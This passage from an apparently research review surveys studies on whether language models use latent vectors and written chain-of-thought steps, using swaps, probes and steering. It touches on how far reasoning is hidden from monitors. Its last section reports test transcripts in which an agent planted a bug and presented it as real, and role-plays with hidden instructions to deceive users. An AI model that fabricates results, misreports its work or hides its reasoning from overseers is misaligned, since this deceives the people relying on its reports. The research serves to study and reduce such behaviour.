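CODI, a method from 2025, trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode it writes out the steps and the answer. In student mode it produces vectors, passes each through a small extra network, and writes only the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe its three losses:

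L = L_teacher + L_student + L_match

The first two are the usual losses for predicting text. The third pushes the student's activations at the colon just before the answer toward those the teacher has there after writing out its steps. None of these losses specifies what any particular vector should represent.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, argue that this lack of guidance makes training unstable. When they increased the number of vectors in Coconut to five, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The vectors became nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no plus or minus signs. Their remedy is a second network, a decoder, that has to write out step *k* from the vector zₖ:

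L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₍<ₜ₎)

Here yₖ,ₜ is token *t* of the *k*th written step, and yₖ,₍<ₜ₎ are the tokens before it. In Carmen's problem, the decoder receives the second vector and has to produce "5 × 8 = 40" one token at a time. The loss is low only if the vector contains enough information to identify that step. Training adds this loss to the usual one for the answer, and the model answers new questions without the decoder.

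With GPT-2, the new loss raised Coconut's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that writes its steps. CODI's accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 42.6%. Wei and colleagues report a larger gain for CODI, 3.4 points, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. But when Ferreira and colleagues tested the released versions of that model, they measured a gain of 0.6 points, from 55.5% without the loss to 56.1% with it.

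These results concern accuracy and readability, so they don't show whether later steps use what the decoder reads. The loss also changes the weights that produce the vectors, so the model might simply get better at arithmetic.

### Which kinds of training help

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared several kinds of training on GPT-2. Some models learned only from final answers, while others started with written steps that training gradually replaced, as in Coconut. The table shows the best accuracy with no extra loss, with a loss that pulls each vector toward the average word vector of its written step, and with a decoder loss like SIM-CoT's:

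| Training | No extra loss | Match the average word vector | Decode to the written step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 18.3% | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Written steps gradually replaced | 31.2% | 23.2% | 34.9% |

A model that answered directly scored 18.7%, and one that wrote its steps scored 43.1%. The decoder loss did not help models that otherwise learned only from answers, but it added 3.7 points when training also gradually replaced written steps. The gain was 7.9 points with two vectors per step.

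Gradual replacement made a bigger difference, probably because it trains each vector to help predict the steps that follow. If the first step is a vector and the second is still written out, the model has to predict the second step from that vector and the question. When training used answers alone, Chen and colleagues found that the training signal reached mainly the first vector and faded for the rest. Part of the benefit of gradual replacement depended on restarting the optimizer each time training replaced another step. Without the restarts, accuracy reached only 24.7%.

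Matching the average word vector of each step made the models worse. Chen and colleagues argue that the average loses too much information. But a model that was given the correct averages scored 41.2%, close to the score for written reasoning. The main difficulty therefore seems to be producing those vectors from the question.

They also trained a separate decoder on the finished vectors and found that the models with the most readable steps were the most accurate. This is a correlation across a few training methods, so it doesn't establish their claim that decodability is a prerequisite for performance. Training that improves arithmetic could make the vectors easier to read without making the readable part useful.

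Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, came closer to written reasoning with a method called LOTUS, which scored within one point of it with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. LOTUS gives each written step a block of vectors and refines all the blocks together by running the model over them several times. It trains each vector to decode to one token of the step through the model's own output layer.

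This resembles the logit-lens loss that failed to help models combine facts they had been taught. One difference is that LOTUS feeds the readable vectors back in as inputs before the model answers, and the loss on the answer trains the model to work with them.

### Swapping a hidden value

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested use directly in a small three-layer transformer that they trained with CODI. The model receives three numbers and has to compute

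s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1

s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50 each time. For the inputs 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate value s₂ is 25. The answer s₃ is 26, the remainder of 76.

The intermediate value was readable at all six hidden steps. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 36–71%, depending on the step, and probes identified it almost perfectly.

Liang and Pan then paired problems with the same last number but different intermediate values. In one pair, the first problem's answer is 26, and the second problem has the inputs 5, 7 and 3, which give an intermediate value of 36 and an answer of 9. If we replace the first problem's activation with the second's and the model uses the new value, its answer should change from 26 to 9.

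The table shows how often swaps at different positions produced the partner's answer. The last column comes from another test, in which the answer position could read, besides the question, only one of the hidden steps or the tokens that mark their start and end.

| Position | Partner's answer after a swap | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 90.1% | 4.9% |
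| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

The hidden steps come after all three inputs, so a swapped activation could already contain the partner's finished answer. Another patch makes this unlikely. Liang and Pan changed the third number, which made the model's answer wrong, and then restored the original activations at the hidden steps. If those activations contained the finished answer, restoring them should have corrected some answers, but it corrected none. Restoring the activation at the answer position did work. The model therefore seems to take the intermediate value from the hidden steps and combine it with the third number only when it answers.

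However, the swap also moves any copies of the first two numbers, so without a clamp we can't tell whether the model uses the decoded 25 itself.

Step 5 still contains useful information despite the drop from 90% to 0.5%. A swap at the start token changes the later steps too, because each hidden step takes the previous activation as its input. A swap at step 5 leaves the original value in steps 1–4, where the answer position can still read it. When Liang and Pan blocked those other positions, step 5 alone supported 47% accuracy, so the model could use the value there but normally relied on earlier copies.

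With three operations, both intermediate values were usually readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, even in chains of 31 operations. When Liang and Pan used the remainder after dividing by 41 instead of 50, accuracy fell sharply and the readable values disappeared from longer chains.

The reason may be that 41 is prime. With a modulus of 50, some multiplications erase differences between earlier values. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so ten different starting values lead to each one. Only 20 of the numbers from 1 to 49 preserve all the differences, and the chance that four randomly chosen multipliers in a row do so is (20/49)⁴, or about 3%. With a modulus of 41, no multiplier from 1 to 40 erases any differences, so the model has to keep track of the whole chain. The model may therefore appear to reason step by step on long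 problems because it doesn't need most of the steps to get the answer.

### Why other studies find less use

Swaps between exam questions had much smaller effects. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), swapping Coconut's vectors between multiple-choice questions changed only 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, while swapping written reasoning changed 53–75%. Since accuracy also barely fell after the vector swaps, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders that don't carry real reasoning.

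But these models were trained on a different task, judging whether something belongs to a category, so they may never have learned to use vectors for exam questions, many of which mainly require knowledge. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written chain can state the other question's answer, which the model may simply repeat.

The task matters even when researchers train a separate model for each one. In Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, GPT-2 models solved either arithmetic word problems or graph problems, which require following a series of category statements. This table shows their accuracy with the hidden steps and after removing them:

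| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed | Graph | Graph, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Pause tokens instead of vectors | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Coconut and CODI needed their hidden steps for arithmetic but not for graph problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same split between types of task. On two sets of logic problems, their Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answer with or without hidden steps. This helps reconcile Liang and Pan's strong effects on arithmetic with the weak effects on exam questions.

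The last row of the table shows a control model that has extra tokens to compute over but never feeds an activation back in as the next input. Its intermediate results still appeared in the logit lens more often than CODI's did, although the model was less accurate and lost only 5 points when Aswal and colleagues removed the extra tokens. A model can therefore have readable intermediate results without feeding activations back in.

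For arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe often decoded whole solutions, not just single values. They searched the top ten tokens at each hidden step for a valid calculation in which the operands appeared before their results. Depending on the model, they found one in up to 65–93% of correctly answered problems, and less often when the answer was wrong. This is consistent with the models following the expected steps, but the search tests only whether the numbers can be decoded.

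A model that fails without its hidden steps does not necessarily benefit from them. If it has always answered after six vectors, it may fail without them because it has never learned to answer directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models to answer both with and without hidden steps. On arithmetic, the hidden steps improved accuracy by at most 5.9 points, and two of the four models did slightly better without them.

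*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaced one vector at a time with zeros. In several models, this changed about 10–20% or more of arithmetic answers, compared with mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 90% from Liang and Pan's swaps, which includes only changes to one predicted answer. The zeroing results include any change, and zeroing can miss a value that other vectors also contain.

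Li and colleagues also mapped how the vectors affect one another. They zeroed the vector at step *t*, made the model answer after a later step *s*, and measured how much the predicted answer changed:

influence of *t* on *s* = average KL(pₛ before the edit ‖ pₛ after it)

Here pₛ is the model's probability distribution over answer tokens after step *s*, and KL measures how much two distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Written steps mainly affected the next step, but hidden steps often affected much later ones. Correct reasoning can produce this pattern. In Carmen's problem, the 30 isn't needed to compute the 40, but it is needed for the final sum.

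Aswal and colleagues found that even vectors a model doesn't need can influence its answer. On graph problems, they could change Coconut's answers by amplifying, up to 100 times, the directions to which its predictions were most sensitive. They conclude that use is a matter of degree, but the effects at high strengths may show what the vectors can do rather than what they normally do. They also describe *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) as finding that early vectors are hubs for steering the answer, which fits the strong effects of Liang and Pan's early swaps.

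### Reasoning over filler tokens

Some ordinary models can use extra positions without training in latent reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed meaningless filler, such as dots or counting numbers, between a question and its answer. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, though the model doesn't feed its activations back in as inputs. With the filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations.

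Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values by applying the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers. They subtracted each token's average score across questions, to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, and added up the remaining scores. Among correctly answered questions, the intermediate values were the top candidates in 35–85% of cases, depending on the model and task. When they gave another language model the top 50 tokens and had it guess the values, the range rose to 82–94%.

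The higher range partly reflects help from context. On questions that add two facts, the guesser identified both of DeepSeek's numbers in 82% of cases, but in only 36% after Brauer and colleagues removed the words from its list. A word such as "tungsten" can help the guesser pick out 74, the element's atomic number. For systems of equations, whose variable names and numbers are arbitrary, the guesser added almost nothing, but the intermediate value was already among DeepSeek's top two candidates in 82% of cases.

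They also tested whether the filler affects the answer. They replaced what later positions can read from the filler with the corresponding information from another question (the donor), which had a different fact but the same number to add. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. For systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from about 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. The edit changed 35% of answers to these systems, so most of the new answers fit neither problem.

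On questions with two facts, Brauer and colleagues replaced only the 12 positions where the lens could best read the first number. This produced 93% of the rise in rank from replacing the whole filler region, while replacing the other 41 positions produced only 17%. The readable positions clearly contain information that helps determine the answer.

However, these swaps don't establish that the model adds the prompt's number to a new fact. The filler comes after the question, so it could also contain the finished sum. A swap could distinguish these possibilities if the donor question were tungsten's atomic number (74) plus 20 and the original question were Mozart's age at death plus 93. The model should then answer 167 (74 + 93) if it takes only the fact from the filler, or 94 if it takes the finished sum.

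### A faint sum in a looped model

Ouro-1.4B is a language model that runs the same layers up to four times, which could let it do one step per loop. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin found that when the model answered word problems directly, its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came in the second loop, which also helped on tasks without arithmetic, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the loops perform separate steps.

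Shalev Merin therefore looked for an unwritten sum in problems such as 30 + 30 − 13, where that sum is 60 and the answer is 47. The sum wasn't readable before the model began its answer, but it became faintly readable after the model wrote the 4, just before it wrote the 7.

The signal also matched the operation. When the first step was addition, the sum of the first two numbers explained 0.6% of the remaining variance in the activations, compared with 0.4% for their difference. When it was subtraction, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. The score was 0.63, above the 0.30 threshold that Shalev Merin used to rule out a general mixture of the inputs.

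Even so, Ouro may not have used the sum to compute the answer. If its activation contains the answer's last digit, 7, and a copy of the 3 from 13, adding them gives 10, which ends in 0 just as 30 + 30 does. A probe can't distinguish this from a sum the model calculated first.

To test whether the model uses the sum, Shalev Merin clamped the directions for the sum to their values from another problem at the end of the first three loops. This changed the written digit to the other problem's digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. But clamping the directions for the difference, which these problems didn't require, worked slightly more often than clamping those for the sum. The 4% could therefore come from overlap with other information, especially since this experiment didn't use the later version of the clamp, which removes copied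 digits.

Shalev Merin tested a similar clamp on small models that were known to use an intermediate value. The clamp still changed 44–98% of their answers after the data used to fit it was weakened to match Ouro's faint signal. This makes it less likely that Ouro relies heavily on the sum at that position. But Ouro could store the sum differently from the small models or use it at another position, so it's still unclear whether Ouro uses the sum.

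## Does a model compute from the steps it writes out or is ready to state?

A model computes from some of the steps it writes, but many of them have almost no effect on its answer. Anyone can read a written step, and the model can read it back through attention. We can test whether the model uses a step by changing a number in it and seeing whether the answer changes. There is also some evidence that training a model to state a principle when interrupted makes it act on that principle when no one interrupts.

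### Scoring each written step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the True Thinking Score to measure how much each sentence in a chain of thought matters. They stop the model right after a sentence, add "The final result is", and record the probability it assigns to the answer it gives after the full chain. Then they change each number in the sentence by up to 3 and measure again. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it instead.

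The earlier sentences may contain the same information, so a model might not need this one. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat both measurements after altering the numbers in all the earlier sentences:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

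score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

In the crossword problem from the last section, the written steps were 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Suppose changing the second step's 40 to 42 lowers the probability of "70" from 0.9 to 0.6, or from 0.3 to 0.1 if the first step is also wrong. The second step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.25.

Most real steps score far lower. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, steps from a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Larger models also write many steps with little effect. On another set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% from Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less.

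Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. In one example, a model checked its simplification of a trigonometric expression, and altering the check changed the model's confidence in the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

The score does identify steps that matter. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

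But a low score doesn't prove that the model never uses a step, because the model has to answer immediately in this test. After "10 × 3 = 30", it still has two calculations to do. If it can't do them without writing them out, it is unlikely to answer "70" whether the written result is 30 or 32, and the step scores near zero even if the model later adds the 30. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if early steps often score low for this reason.

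A high score is ambiguous too, because changing "the total is 70" to "the total is 72" would make "70" less likely even if the model only copies the last number it wrote. The score also doesn't measure whether the model switches to the answer the altered step implies, so it is a weaker test of use than the one that turned 27 into 36.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) has the model finish its response many times from different points in the chain, instead of requiring an immediate answer. A step matters if it changes how those responses turn out. When the prompt contained a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", most responses had no step that made a substantial difference.

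Other tests remove steps. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in most general-purpose models, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on grade-school word problems. A model may be able to redo a missing step, though, so these results don't show that it didn't use the step when it was there.

### Where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) criticize tests that alter the chain of thought, because the result depends on how the model interprets the altered text. They instead cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. They kept only problems that the model couldn't answer without a chain.

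In gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, confidence in an answer usually jumped at a single sentence in the chain of thought. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. The jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest in the same chain. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through the chain in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems, but only 13–23% in a Gemma model.

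This could explain why so few steps get a high True Thinking Score. If the answer emerges at one sentence, the sentences before it will score low even when the model uses them to reach that answer.

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers on either side of the boundary in AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

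The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The experiment that altered the earlier numbers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to catch the errors. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so those steps can mislead the model even if it doesn't need them to reach its answer.

### Steering a model to follow a step

Zhao and colleagues also found a direction that makes a model rely more or less on a written step. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9, then subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. This direction is meant to control whether the model uses whatever the step contains. It doesn't specify a number or an operation, unlike the edits that tried to turn a minus into a plus.

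Zhao and colleagues tested the direction with altered steps. When the model had ignored an altered step and answered correctly, they added the direction at every token of the step, which should make the model follow the error and answer incorrectly. When the altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, they subtracted the direction, which should restore the right answer. The table shows how often each edit changed the answer on AIME problems, using the best layer for each method. They had found the direction using problems from a different competition.

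| Model | Made to follow the step | Random direction | Made to ignore the step | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 55.5% | 1.5% | 53.6% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 38.0% | 2.5% | 47.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron | 39.0% | 6.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

The first test has the larger gap, but it counts any wrong answer as a success. If the altered step implies 72 and the steered model answers 15, the edit has disrupted the calculation, but the model hasn't followed the step. Comparing with random directions helps rule out damage that any edit of that size would cause, though this direction could still be unusually disruptive.

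A third experiment by Zhao and colleagues required the right answer. It used cases where the earlier steps were wrong and the model ignored its own correct check of them. Adding the direction to the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers. This is better evidence that the model used the check, although it might have copied a result from the check instead of calculating anything.

The direction seems to work partly through attention. Adding it increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. But multiplying the attention to a step by 100 at one layer caused errors on only 5–25% of answers, usually fewer than steering did. To measure how much of the effect depends on attention, researchers would have to hold attention at its normal level across the layers while steering.

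### Starting a written chain

Steering can also make a model start writing steps when the prompt asks only for an answer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to compare activations under prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and prompts asking for a direct answer. They picked the features that differed most, tested each by steering, and kept those that helped. One feature was enough in each of two Llama models, while Qwen and Gemma models needed five to ten.

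They strengthened these features only while the model produced its first token. After that, the model ran normally:

| Model and problems | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Prompt asks for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, word problems | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, word problems | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logical deduction | 50.8% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
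| Llama-3.3-70B, logical deduction | 94.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, graduate-level science | 28.7% | 28.2% | 20.7% |

The gains on word problems are large, and the steered Llama models used far fewer tokens than the ones prompted to write out steps. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 53 tokens instead of 268.

Steering helped little on the science questions, where asking for steps made all six models do worse. But when asked for steps, three of the models wrote responses that averaged 495–510 tokens with little variation, which suggests that many responses hit a limit near 512 before reaching an answer. A reasoning model that could write over 3,500 tokens improved from 34.3% to 41.4% with steering. So the poor results may be due more to the length limit than to reasoning being unhelpful for science.

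Steering changes how the response begins. Before steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens on a word problem were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". Afterward, the most likely first token was "Let", which often begins an explanation. Waiting until the second token to steer the single feature lost most of the benefit.

This is very different from making the model carry out a particular hidden operation. For (7 − 2) × 3, the edit might make the model write "Let's subtract first: 7 − 2 = 5", but the model gets the subtraction from the problem, not the edit, and then works from its own text. He et al. likewise conclude that the feature marks a mode of responding, since its strength didn't predict whether an answer was right. Starting the model's response with "Let", without steering, would show how much of the gain comes from the first word alone.

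The feature doesn't just respond to words that make text look like reasoning. When a prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate a problem using "First" and "Next" without calculating anything, the feature was even less active than for direct answers.

He and colleagues also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while the prompt asked for steps. Accuracy on word problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed about as long. This suggests the features affect more than length, but suppressing 25 features at every token could also have damaged the model in general. Accuracy on the science questions didn't fall, but it was already below the 25% expected from guessing.

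### Answers that are readable before the chain

If a model already has its answer before it writes any steps, the steps might only justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five Gemma and Qwen models, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probes predicted the model's final answer from its activation just before the chain of thought began. They scored the probes with AUC, the ranking measure used in the Pythia study. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

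They also replaced the chain with an ellipsis, or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models, with 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task:

| Question | Probe AUC before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
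| Is this behavior acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written steps tended to improve accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, rose from 65.4% without written steps to 89.6% with them. This fits the idea that when a question needs more steps, the model works out more of the answer while writing.

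On the anachronism questions, the answer was almost perfectly readable before the models wrote out any steps, and the models rarely needed the steps to reach it. Yet wrong steps changed more than half of their answers. A readable early answer therefore doesn't make the written steps irrelevant, because they can still override it.

On harder puzzles, a model may not have an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Han and colleagues probed Qwen3.5-4B at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, and recovered its final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing. After writing out its reasoning, the model got 98.7% of these puzzles right. This result gives no reason to think the model had solved the puzzles in advance, though the probe could have missed an answer stored in another form.

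Cox and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction while the model wrote its response. They report in a conference abstract of the study, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, that this flipped more than half of the answers. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because an edit that reduced the model to guessing would also flip about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. But the probe's direction also flipped more answers than other directions of the same length in every comparison, most clearly in the two largest models, and this is stronger evidence.

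The written reasoning changed in different ways. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In others, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. GPT-5-mini judged a sample of 200 responses with flipped answers:

- 47 used false premises that supported the new answer.
- 40 used true premises that didn't support it.
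- 108 used false premises that didn't support it either.
- 5 seemed sound, which must be a mistake because the answers were wrong.

The largest group weakens the argument that the models still reasoned well and merely defended a different answer. In the Messi example, the edit may also have changed the written premise first, and the model may then have worked out its answer from it. If so, the written step still had a causal role.

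The 40 responses with true premises suggest that steering can change an answer without going through the written steps. But Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its answer, which may have just made "yes" or "no" more likely at the end. They propose stopping the steering before the answer to separate these possibilities.

Steering had almost no effect in gpt-oss-20b, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, though this kind of steering may also have been unsuitable for the model.

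Reasoning models can still make some choices early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use an external tool, such as a search engine. In some cases, a probe could read the decision before the model wrote any reasoning tokens. Steering changed 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

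### Training what a model would say if interrupted

A model can also be ready to state something it never writes. The Jacobian lens experiments showed that swapping such an unspoken word for another can change the model's answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked whether training a model to say something in a given situation also makes the model act on it in that situation. They call their method counterfactual reflection training.

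They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To create a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task.

The training examples contained the unfinished task, the question and the model's answer, but not the list of principles. Training adjusted the model only to predict that answer, not to continue the task in a better way. During testing, no one asked the model to reflect.

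One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself and then had to report on its progress. Another language model graded the reports from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. The second test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as by overstating a legal risk to earn higher fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

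After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens before the model began its response. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Test | Original model | Original model, directions removed | Trained model | Trained model, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
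| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions undid most of the improvement without affecting the original model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The second result is much weaker. The same edit also made the original model more deceptive. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original before the edit and 0.25 lower after it, so it kept about three-quarters of its advantage.

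The first test is good evidence that training a model to state a principle can lead it to use related representations elsewhere, but it doesn't show that readiness to state the principle caused the change. Training on thousands of thoughtful answers about honesty may have made the model more honest in general, and the words in the lens may be part of that broader change. A useful comparison would be to train another model on the same answers, attached to unrelated tasks. If only the original pairing improved behavior, that would suggest the improvement depends on what the model is ready to state in each situation.

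The experiment also concerns principles of behavior, which don't determine a single correct next step as an inner result does. Removing "honest" can show that the model needs the representation, but not that it computes a particular answer from it. For a comparable test in arithmetic, researchers could train a model to state the inner result of problems such as (7 − 2) × 3 whenever someone interrupts it. They could then change that result inside the model during an uninterrupted run and check whether the answer changes to match, as in the test that turned 27 into 36.
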